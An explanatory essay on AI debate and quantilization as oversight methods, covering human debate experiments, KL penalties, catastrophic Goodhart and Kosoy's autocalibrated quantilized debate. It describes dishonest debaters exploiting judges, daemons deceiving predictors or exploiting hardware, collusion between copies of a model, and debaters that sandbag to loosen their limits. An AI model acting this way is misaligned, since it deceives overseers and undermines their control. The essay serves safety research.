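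Chance causes a different problem. Suppose Alice presents a simulation of fifty years of storms as typical, but every year in it is milder than average. If half of all years are that mild, Bob can't object to any single one, but the probability of fifty in a row is about one in 10¹⁵. A judge who checks only one disputed step will miss this kind of lie. Bob might expose it by comparing the total with the historical record, but Irving and colleagues do not believe that such evidence always exists.

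### Judges who make mistakes

The assumption of an error-free judge is important because even rare errors can decide the debate. Suppose a judge rules correctly on 99 percent of individual bridge steps and always makes the same mistakes. In a sound analysis, the judge would wrongly reject about ten steps, and a dishonest Bob can win every time by steering the debate to one of them. The judge could therefore reject every sound analysis of this length.

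Alice's remedy is to keep arguing about the disputed step until the judge sees why it is correct. Whether this works depends on the kind of mistake the judge is making. A slip in multiplication is easy to correct, but belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, can be harder. A debate also follows a single line of argument, which may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

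Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, choosing people who judge well, and training them. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Voting doesn't correct a misconception that all three share, and self-play will find such misconceptions because exploiting them works on every judge. Designers could also identify the questions on which human verdicts are unreliable and avoid using debate for them. All of these measures assume that the judge is weighing arguments, so they don't protect against an utterance that stops the judge from reasoning.

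There is some evidence that judges do better when they are careful. The commenter phone.spinning, who co-wrote a later study that used human debaters, said that many of the judges' errors in debates looked easy to avoid. Phone.spinning and a co-author judged 36 of the human debates themselves and got every one right, though they probably knew the format far better than an ordinary judge would.

### Human debaters in 2019

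In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team tested the rules with people in place of the AI debaters, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little calculation but confuse most people. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

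At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the researchers planned to collect verdicts from online workers. The workers rushed, so the researchers switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. The researchers then aimed for over 90 percent correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes spent on each.

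In theory, an honest debater should narrow the debate to the flaw, but the dishonest debaters found ways to prevent this. They ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to gain control of the conversation. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. If the honest debater only attacked this framework and never presented a better one, the judge was more likely to decide wrongly. Barnes told Filan that a more attentive judge would not necessarily solve the problem. When two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson has no way to know which accusation to pursue.

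The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, the debaters simultaneously write two to four short claims each to support their positions, then object to parts of each other's case. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round covers only one challenged objection, and the judge's ruling on the last round decides the whole debate.

Someone still has to choose which objection to pursue. Barnes described a later rule that lets a debater make this choice by giving up a small part of their score. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is recovers those points by winning, while a dishonest one who keeps steering towards flaws that don't exist keeps giving up points and loses.

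### Questioning an earlier copy

The stricter rules exposed a problem with ambiguous language. In one debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement doesn't, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. A judge who looked at only one claim could easily miss the switch, and the honest debater had too few characters to explain it.

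Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. Here, the honest debater would question a copy from when the opponent first wrote "the iceberg" and ask whether it included the air. Because this copy comes from before the attack, it can't tailor its answer to the claim being attacked. If it commits to one meaning, the honest debater attacks the claim that this meaning makes false. If it answers at random, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge two contradictory answers. If the copy picks each meaning with equal probability, the chance that ten answers all agree is about one in 500.

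The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote. This also helps with long calculations. Suppose each step of the bridge analysis produces the forces on 100,000 parts of the structure. Alice can't state them all at the midpoint, and if she describes them vaguely, she can adjust the description to fit whichever half Bob disputes. With cross-examination, Bob can ask an early copy of Alice for the force on any one part. This effectively commits her to all 100,000 numbers, though the judge sees only a few.

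In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues say that it also seems to help in practice, but they give this as an impression from their debates and not as a measured rise in accuracy. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same word for a different method, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to an error.)

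Experimenters can easily save a copy of an AI model but not of a person, so the human experiments needed substitutes. In one substitute, a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the earlier round, make the opponent settle on a meaning, and replay the debate from there. This works only if both debaters act in good faith. The team also devised, but had not tried, a version with two people on each side, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers using only the earlier context.

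Cross-examination might also make training unstable. A dishonest debater has to give the same answers as its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move or lose but can't agree on one in secret. They suspect that this game has no equilibrium for training to reach. They also found that cross-examination doesn't stop a dishonest debater from presenting an argument so long or confusing that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't find the error.

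## Quantilizers: a proxy utility, a base distribution and a limit on optimization

Self-play rewards a debater for any statement that wins, even if it wins only because of a flaw in the judge. Better judges and stricter rules make such statements rarer, but a strong enough search can still find the ones that remain. Developers could also limit the search, so that a debater seldom says anything that people would almost never say. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a general method for this, which she called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a system that maximizes expected utility.

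### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer uses a proxy utility, a base distribution and a limit. The proxy utility U gives every possible output a score. The base distribution D gives every output a probability, such as the probability that a trusted inspector would write a particular report. The limit is the quantilization parameter q, a number above 0 and at most 1. The quantilizer ranks the outputs by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together have probability q under D, and picks one at random in proportion to D.

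With q = 0.1, for example, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth of the reports that the inspector might write, ranked by the judge's rating. If the inspector would write one of these reports twice as often as another, so will the quantilizer. With q = 1, it copies the inspector. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to always writing the highest-rated report the inspector could write. It never produces anything that has zero probability under D, whatever the value of q.

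A debate verdict may record only who won, so a quantilizer for debate needs a rule for tied scores. Suppose 30 percent of the arguments in the base distribution D win. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has to choose a tenth of the distribution from among these tied arguments, and an arbitrary choice might favour the worst of them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines quantilizers so that tied outputs share the probability in proportion to D. Every winning argument then becomes about 3.3 times as likely as it was under D, and lowering q below 0.3 changes nothing. To optimize harder, the debater would need a finer score, such as an estimated chance of winning.

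### The limit on expected harm

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer produces output a. Outputs above the cutoff have Q(a) = D(a)/q, and outputs below it have Q(a) = 0. An output exactly at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is never more than D(a)/q. So no output is more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution.

Now suppose that the true utility of an output is V(a) = U(a) − C(a), where C(a) is a cost that the proxy misses. Nobody needs to know C, but it must never be negative. The expected cost under the quantilizer is then

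E_Q[C] = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)C(a) = E_D[C]/q.

If an inspector's reports cause $100 of unnoticed damage on average, a 0.1-quantilizer's reports cause at most $1,000 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. If the heap has 10,000 apples and the quantilizer picks at random from the best-looking 1,000, its chance of getting the rotten one is at most one in 1,000, even if that apple looks the most delicious and a maximizer would therefore always take it.

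The guarantee requires the expected cost under D to be small. *when to use quantilization* justifies this assumption by arguing that people who write down a score may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If k is an upper limit on the expected cost under D, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least E_Q[U] − k/q.

Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee of this kind. If a system makes some output 1/q times as likely as under D, then in the worst case all the hidden cost comes from that output, and the expected cost is k/q. Among systems that never exceed the ratio 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it puts as much probability on the best-scoring outputs as the limit allows.

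Adding a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score does not give the same protection. *when to use quantilization* points out that a system that maximizes the combined score tends to settle on a single output. If that output has a base probability of one in a billion, its cost can be a billion times k.

Another worry is that a system aiming for merely good results might build a maximizer to do the job for it. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this if D gives such delegation a very low probability.

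### Hidden benefits

The guarantee can fail if the proxy misses benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of all inspectors spend their last hour phoning the builder about small defects, which has a hidden benefit of 100. The others spend it polishing their prose while the defects get worse, which causes a hidden harm of 100. On average the hidden effects cancel out, so the base distribution looks harmless. But polished reports get higher ratings, so a 0.5-quantilizer copies only the inspectors who polish, and causes a hidden harm of 100 every time.

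*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends Taylor's guarantee to this case. If the hidden benefit of an output never exceeds c, the guarantee weakens by c(1 − q)/q, which is 100 in the example. If neither benefits nor costs are bounded, only exact imitation of D keeps any guarantee. If only costs are bounded, either imitation or full optimization offers a better guarantee than quantilization.

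Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which an agent could earn a high score without doing what the designer wanted. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. The agent trained to maximize the score leaned over until it fell. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human attempts, did better than the maximizing agent on all three tasks.

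Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly did better than imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to pinball. A strict cutoff also leaves little data to learn from. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1 percent was fewer than four.

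### A usable range for q

Smaller values of q give better scores but also allow more harm. Suppose good answers to a hard question have a total probability of 10⁻⁵ under D, and harmful answers 10⁻⁹. In the worst case, the harmful answers score highest, followed by the good ones and then everything else.

| q | Chance of a good answer | Upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
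| 10⁻³ | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0% | 1 in 1 |

At q = 10⁻³, the system is very safe but usually gives a useless answer. At q = 10⁻⁵, it almost always gives a good one. As q falls further, harmful answers increasingly replace good ones, until at 10⁻⁹ every answer is harmful. A developer who wants at least a 10 percent chance of a good answer and at most a 1 percent chance of a harmful one can choose any q from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴.

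This range exists because good answers are 10,000 times as common as harmful ones under D. If both had probability 10⁻⁵, every setting would allow a chance of harm at least as great as the chance of success. The base distribution therefore has to be safe among its highest-scoring outputs, not just overall. If one human report in 1,000 earns a top rating by concealing a defect, a 0.001-quantilizer might produce only such reports.

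Developers would not know these probabilities in advance, and testing with a mild limit might not reveal the danger. *Embedded Agency* warns that a system's own optimization may not produce adversaries until that optimization is powerful. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open problem the question of when a quantilizing agent could adapt its threshold as it acts.

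### Limits on separate moves multiply

Applying a limit of q = 0.1 separately to each statement allows much more optimization over a whole debate than over a single statement. In a debate of six statements, each can be up to ten times as likely as it would be under D, given everything before it, so the whole transcript can be up to 10⁶ times as likely.

Suppose human debaters exaggerate slightly in one statement out of ten, independently each time. They would then exaggerate six times in a row in only one debate in a million. If a slight exaggeration always improves the score, 0.1-quantilizers will exaggerate every time, so six in a row becomes certain. A judge who could discount one exaggeration may still reach the wrong verdict after six.

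The multiplication matters for harm that builds up over several moves. The probability of harm that needs only one bad statement grows much more slowly. If such a statement has probability at most 10⁻⁹ under D at every move, whatever came before, then six moves at q = 0.1 give a total probability of at most 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Limiting the factor for the whole transcript to ten would require q = 0.68 for each of the six moves. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so limiting each token separately gives an even weaker overall limit. At q = 0.925, a quantilizer discards only the worst 7.5 percent at each token, yet over 256 tokens the factor can exceed 400 million. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

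One remedy is to apply a single limit to strategies for the whole debate, although these are much harder to list and rank than single statements. A developer who trains a model to copy a quantilizer and then quantilizes the copy risks the same multiplication.

### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to search for a good output is best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from the base and keeps the one with the highest score. An output can be kept only if it is drawn, and the probability of drawing it at least once is at most N times its base probability. Best-of-N sampling therefore has the same upper limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. This is why writing five reports and keeping the best-rated one, in the earlier example, made a fooling report at most five times as likely.

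Under the same limit, a 0.01-quantilizer always produces something from the top 1 percent of the base distribution, while the best of 100 draws does so only about 63 percent of the time. Best-of-N is easier to run, however, because it doesn't require knowing the cutoff for the top 1 percent.

Either method requires a lot of resources when the limit is loose. At q = 10⁻⁵, a system that uses sampling needs about 100,000 reports to find one in the top fraction. People could not rate that many, so a model would have to predict their ratings, and its predictions would add errors.

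### The KL penalty

When developers train a language model on human ratings, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a base model. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in the ratings. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a model π and a base D,

KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/D(a)).

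The KL divergence of π from D is the average, over outputs sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the output to D's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A quantilizer with no ties at the cutoff has a KL divergence of ln(1/q), which is about 2.3 nats for q = 0.1.

The training objective is then to maximize E[U] − β·KL(π‖D), where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the optimal π(a) is proportional to D(a)·exp(U(a)/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the score as the evidence.

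A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every output above its cutoff by the same amount, while the KL solution's multiplier keeps rising with the score. With β = 1, a lead of 10 points multiplies an output's odds against its rival by about 22,000, and a lead of 20 points by about 485 million. If every score lies between 0 and 1, as a predicted verdict does, the KL penalty provides a limit like the quantilizer's, because no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the base distribution.

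In general, though, a small KL does not rule out a large increase in a rare harm. Suppose a model raises the probability of one harmful output from 10⁻⁹ to 1 percent and otherwise behaves like the base. Its KL from the base is about 0.15 nats, because the change affects only one output in a hundred. A quantilizer with the same KL would have q = 0.86 and could raise the probability only to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹.

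### Errors with heavy tails

Under the KL penalty, such a change would raise the objective only if the harmful output scored extremely well. Kwa and colleagues study when this can happen. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose the base model's chance of a rating above t is 1/t². If a model raises its chance of a rating above 1,000 from one in a million to 1 percent, its average rating rises by about 20 points and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of a rating above 100,000 from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴ also adds about 20 points, but the divergence is only 0.0013 nats. By aiming for rarer and more extreme ratings, the model can make the divergence arbitrarily small for the same gain. With a light tail, where the chance of a rating above t is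 e^(−t), adding 20 points always requires a divergence of at least about 17 nats.

If these extreme ratings come from errors, the model can get an enormous proxy score while being no more useful than the base. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit.

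Quantilizers have a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a system that samples from the base but keeps only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. When the errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true utility back to its level under the base, because almost all of the highest scores are then the result of error. Taylor's guarantee still limits the expected cost, but reducing q further no longer brings any benefit.

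Strong selection can fail even when a judge's errors have light tails. Suppose the judge rates excellent and terrible reports exactly but makes large random errors, averaging zero, on ordinary ones. Strong selection will then mostly find ordinary reports that the judge overrated by chance. Kwa and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind to show why their positive results require the error to be independent of true quality, a condition they say seems not to hold in practice.

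Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The scores of ordinary generated text looked light-tailed, while one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for unusually high-scoring strings, though not through every possible string, and found none that would allow a large gain with little divergence from the base distribution. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would take over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. They suspect that the over-optimization seen in earlier experiments arises because errors depend on true utility.

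Debate has an advantage here because a verdict has a maximum, and a bounded score rules out this form of catastrophic Goodhart. But a bounded score can still be a poor proxy. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. Similarly, a debater may receive the same verdict of "win" whether an omission in a bridge report is small or fatal.

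### A base learned from people

Taylor's guarantee compares the quantilizer with D. If D is a model trained to imitate people, the guarantee doesn't cover how the quantilizer compares with the people themselves, who may behave quite differently from the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference could make a limit on KL divergence ineffective for an advanced system.

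Training penalizes an imitator heavily for ruling out something that people do, but only lightly for allowing something that they never do. If people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 percent, its KL error is about 0.01 nats. A second system that always takes that action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people.

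More data may not close the gap in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that weighs every computable model of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Any such model has a variant with an added instruction to start maximizing reward when some event first happens, such as a request for a report on a bridge longer than ten kilometres. If the instruction takes 20 extra bits, the variant starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The two models make identical predictions until the event happens, so no data from before then can separate them. After the event, the predictor gives reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of about one in a million, even if no human would ever behave that way.

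A system under a KL limit can then switch to this behaviour by using about 20 bits (14 nats) of that limit once, however long the behaviour continues. The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer that chooses among whole strategies. In the table above, harmful answers had a base probability of 10⁻⁹. If a learned base gives them 10⁻⁶, the upper limit on harm at q = 10⁻⁵ rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The developer who could choose any q from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ can now use only 10⁻⁴.

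Longer training helps only as simple unprecedented events run out, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Their ideal predictor considers far more hypotheses than any real model does, so they also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. A trained agent played a teacher, an unmodified copy of Mixtral played a student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. For each 256-token conversation, the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to Mixtral.

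With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used most of the budget, and staying silent used almost none of it. With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction with less success. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original Mixtral's conversations to those of the 20-nat agent about 89 percent of the time. Making the conversations longer without raising the total budget did not make the silences less frequent, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total KL instead of KL per token.

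The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can steer an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, while diverging only slightly from the imitator's original distribution. It does not test whether strategies for seizing control of the reward are also simple enough to require so little divergence, and the systems were too weak to try such strategies.

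Cohen and colleagues' remedy is the cautious imitator described earlier, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns to it. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, a quantilizer built on this base is at most 1/q times as likely as the real human to take any given action, so it cannot take an action that the human would never take. They know of no practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. They suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would not rely on these models without a strong argument that they cover every relevant possibility.

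## Quantilized debate that sets its own limit

A quantilizer's safety depends on its limit, and developers don't know in advance which limit to set. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed letting AI debaters argue about it. In her protocol, autocalibrated quantilized debate (AQD), both debaters are quantilizers, and a series of debates determines how far to relax their limit. Kosoy considered most of the parts familiar but thought the combination was useful. The proposal most likely dates from 2021, because Kosoy promises in it to discuss a "physicalist prior" in a future post, and *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which she and Appel published in late 2021, appears to contain the theory behind that prior.

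### Utterances that stop the judge from reasoning

Debate protects a judge from a misleading argument by letting the opponent answer it. Kosoy mainly worries that a superintelligent debater could use the text to attack the judge's brain, so that the judge no longer weighs arguments at all and even a good reply from the opponent comes too late. She calls such an utterance Lovecraftian, a name that recalls H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, in which forbidden knowledge drives people mad.

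A Lovecraftian utterance would also make the verdict useless as evidence. If Alice can open with one, she wins whatever Bob says next, even if her answer is false. If Bob knows one too, the result depends only on who speaks first. Kosoy considers debates in which the judge reads whole arguments, because she is sceptical of factored cognition.

Nobody has shown that Lovecraftian utterances exist, and developers could hardly train a filter to recognize them without examples. A quantilizer can guard against them without examples, as long as they are extremely rare in its base distribution.

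### Three candidates for the base distribution

In AQD, the proxy utility is the judge's verdict, and the hidden cost is how Lovecraftian an utterance is. Kosoy suggests three base distributions under which the expected cost might be low enough for the quantilizer's guarantee to be useful.

A uniform distribution gives every string of a given length the same probability. Nobody has to train it, so it can't contain a daemon or a bad habit learned from people. But almost all of its strings are gibberish. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 2¹⁶⁶⁴ strings of 350 characters. If English carries roughly one bit of information per character, only about 2³⁵⁰ of these strings are readable, or one in 10³⁹⁶. A debater would need a q about that small to say anything intelligible, so the guarantee is useful only if Lovecraftian strings are much rarer than readable English ones.

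A bounded simplicity prior favours text that a short, fast, randomized program could produce. Choosing it means assuming that such programs are unlikely to produce a Lovecraftian utterance. This is plausible if finding one requires a detailed model of a brain and a long search, but less plausible if a simple pattern is enough. A flickering light, for example, can trigger seizures in some people and takes only a few words to describe. The prior also has its own settings, such as how heavily it penalizes long or slow programs. Kosoy calls this a true weakness of the protocol, though she suspects that safety depends less on these settings than on q. She hopes that brain science will help researchers find settings that match the computational limits of human thought.

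A model trained to imitate human debaters has the most direct evidence in its favour, because people argue constantly and, as far as anyone knows, have never produced a Lovecraftian utterance. The model's statements also make sense from the start. But it is a learned predictor, so developers have to protect it against daemons, and it may give some probability to things no person would say, as Cohen and colleagues argued about imitators in general. Kosoy adds that it may not be feasible to reliably predict anything as rich as a human debater's statements, a problem that amplified imitation shares.

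### A series of debates about the limit

Kosoy wants the debaters to produce a plan for a pivotal act, an action that would remove the danger from badly designed AI. Instructions for building a different, aligned AI would count. AQD searches for a q small enough for the debaters to find such a plan but large enough to make Lovecraftian utterances unlikely:

1. Developers choose a series of limits q₁ > q₂ > q₃ and so on, starting with one that is certainly safe.
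2. Debaters under the limit q₁ argue about whether replacing it with q₂ is a good idea.
3. If the judge rules "yes", debaters under q₂ argue about moving to q₃, and so on.
4. The first "no" ends the series.
5. Debaters under the last limit then debate the pivotal act itself.

Each reduction in q must be small enough not to skip the usable range. In the earlier example, good answers had a base probability of 10⁻⁵ and harmful ones 10⁻⁹, so a developer could accept any q from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷. Dividing q by ten each time gives four values in this range, but dividing by 100,000 could skip it by going straight from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁸.

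Holding the extra debates adds little risk. In the same example, the upper limit on the chance of a harmful answer is one in a billion at q = 1 and rises tenfold with each step, to one in 10,000 at q = 10⁻⁵. The total for all six debates is about 1.1 in 10,000, and the last debate accounts for 90 percent of it.

Developers can also change the AI between debates. Kosoy describes AQD as a series of separate transactions and says its design gives a debater no incentive to resist changes, even in the middle of a debate.

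To train the debaters, Kosoy suggests first learning good models of human judges from passive observation, then refining them through actual debates. She notes that this is the opposite of MIRI's strategy of avoiding human models. A detailed model of the judge could help a debater find a clear explanation, but also a Lovecraftian utterance. The quantilizer's guarantee holds in either case, because it limits how often the debater makes any given statement, however well the debater understands the judge.

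### Predicted verdicts and self-endorsing limits

Small steps can make the series very long. With a uniform base distribution, lowering q from 1 to 10⁻³⁹⁶ by a factor of ten each time takes 396 debates, or about ten working weeks at an hour per debate. Kosoy therefore proposes a system that predicts verdicts, so that people don't have to hold every debate. A "yes" or "no" is much easier to predict than everything the debaters would say.

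This predictor also needs protection against daemons. Even without daemons, it may become less reliable as the series goes on, because its training examples come from debates under strict limits, while the most important rulings concern looser limits that nobody has tried.

In another version, developers adjust q continuously until they find a self-endorsing limit, meaning that debates under this limit conclude that it should stay in place. More than one limit could pass this test. In the running example, debates at 10⁻⁵ might endorse their limit because it already produces good plans, while debates at 10⁻⁹ might do so because a Lovecraftian utterance won. Kosoy looks for the "most aggressive" self-endorsing limit, by which she means the strictest, so developers would take the safest limit that passes.

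### A common interest between the debaters

Two debaters in a zero-sum game can't both gain by cooperating. Kosoy points out that a game between quantilizers is not exactly zero-sum. This is probably because one debater's hidden cost isn't the other's gain.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a debater who argues forcefully incurs a hidden penalty of 0.3. If both debaters argue forcefully and each wins half the time, both average −0.3. If both make empty speeches, each still wins half the time but avoids the penalty, so both average 0. Two copies of the same model might each reason that the other will choose as it does, and both settle on empty speeches without communicating. Kosoy calls this superrational cooperation, and it would leave the judge with no substantive arguments to evaluate.

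One remedy is to design debaters that don't reason this way. Another is to have a single AI choose both sides' moves by searching for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The empty speeches are not an equilibrium, because a debater who switched to forceful statements would win every time and average 0.7.

The subject being debated in AQD could give the two copies another common interest. A debater that cares only about the current verdict has no stake in q. But if training has accidentally given both copies some further aim, both may want a looser limit, and the copy assigned to argue for stopping could deliberately argue badly.

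### Daemons inside and outside the output

Kosoy divides daemons into two kinds. A Cartesian daemon acts only through a system's intended output, for example by biasing a forecast of the verdict. A non-Cartesian daemon acts through the computation itself, for example by exploiting a security flaw in the computer that runs it.

Quantilization gives some protection against a Cartesian daemon in a debater, because the limit also applies to the daemon's statements. This doesn't help if the daemon is in a learned base distribution or in the system that predicts verdicts. For predictions, Kosoy originally listed three further measures:

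- The system predicts only what would happen if it made no prediction. Otherwise a daemon could choose a forecast that comes true because people act on it.
- The system gives a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold.
- The system uses a physicalist prior. Kosoy later marked this measure with the words "Actually, this doesn't work".

The physicalist prior was meant to remove an advantage that a daemon might have over an honest hypothesis. An ordinary predictor needs a theory of the physical world and a bridge rule, which specifies where in that world its data come from and takes many bits to state. A daemon's hypothesis might be that somebody is simulating the predictor at exactly the moment when deceiving it would be useful. This explains the source of the data very briefly, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses could rank it far above the truth.

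In Kosoy and Appel's theory, each hypothesis covers both physical states and computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs, so the hypothesis doesn't need a separate bridge rule.

In another discussion, Kosoy claimed that this takes away the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage without eliminating them. A critic replied that it removes one of their advantages but doesn't solve the problem. Kosoy agreed but said that confidence thresholds would become much more practical. Under the formula given earlier, a 100-bit advantage puts the limit on requests to the human above 10³⁰, while a ten-bit advantage puts it at a little over 2,000. Without a working physicalist prior, the larger figure remains possible, and AQD depends on a threshold that may be impractical.

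Kosoy addresses non-Cartesian daemons by imagining a learned core connected to an ordinary computer, which she calls the envelope. She assumes that the core is too weak to host such a daemon by itself. Quantilizing the core's actions on the envelope then makes dangerous programs unlikely, and developers may be able to describe these programs in more detail than Lovecraftian utterances. The assumption becomes harder to defend as the core grows, since a large network can do a lot of computation on its own.

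AQD then has at least two limits to calibrate, one for utterances and one for actions on the envelope. Kosoy suggests relaxing both together until they reach the Pareto frontier, where improving one thing makes another worse, and then looking for the best point on it. She acknowledges that a very strict limit on the envelope could make the prediction system too weak to be useful, though a more detailed description of dangerous programs might compensate.

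### Good plans and Lovecraftian utterances

The case for AQD rests on three premises:

1. Finding a good plan takes less optimization than finding a Lovecraftian utterance.
2. Once stopping is right, the debater who argues for it can win by presenting a better plan than continuing.
3. Debates under a strict limit are good enough to rule on the next, slightly looser one.

Kosoy supports the first premise by noting that people seem unlikely to be able to design a Lovecraftian utterance in the foreseeable future. She also argues that if solving alignment is no easier than that, the situation is hopeless anyway. This second argument is a reason to act as though the premise were true rather than evidence that it is, and it applies only if there is no safer alternative, such as delaying the most powerful systems.

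Ordinary conversation provides some evidence about how small q can safely be. If eight billion people each say or write a thousand sentences a day, they produce about 3 × 10¹⁵ sentences a year. If none of those were Lovecraftian, the rate is probably below one in 10¹⁵. A debater based on human speech could then use a q of 10⁻¹³ for a single statement and keep the risk under 1 percent. That q is more than small enough if experts would write a good plan once in 100,000 attempts. If they would write one only once in 10²⁰ attempts, the debater needs a q so small that human experience can't show it to be safe.

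A bad plan can also win without being Lovecraftian, even when the judge is still reasoning and the opponent raises every objection it can find. Kosoy assumes that such a plan is harder to produce than a good, defensible one. She argues that people don't worry about coming up with a plan this deceptive by accident, and that it is hard to imagine them writing one even on purpose.

### AI persuasion in 2026

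What people can write may be a poor guide to what AI systems can write. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then rated it again after a text conversation with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

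The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about an unrelated subject, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for different groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment on charitable donations, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. These results matter for AQD because its judge may initially doubt a looser limit and has to act on the debate by approving or rejecting it.

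Still, people can be persuaded without losing their judgment, and nothing in the study resembles a Lovecraftian utterance. The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human reply length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them. The effects also faded, with that of the AI systems falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

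The study is more worrying for Kosoy's assumption about bad plans that win. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, since the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. But each person heard from only one persuader, with no opponent to point out errors, so the setting was closer to consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge, than to debate.

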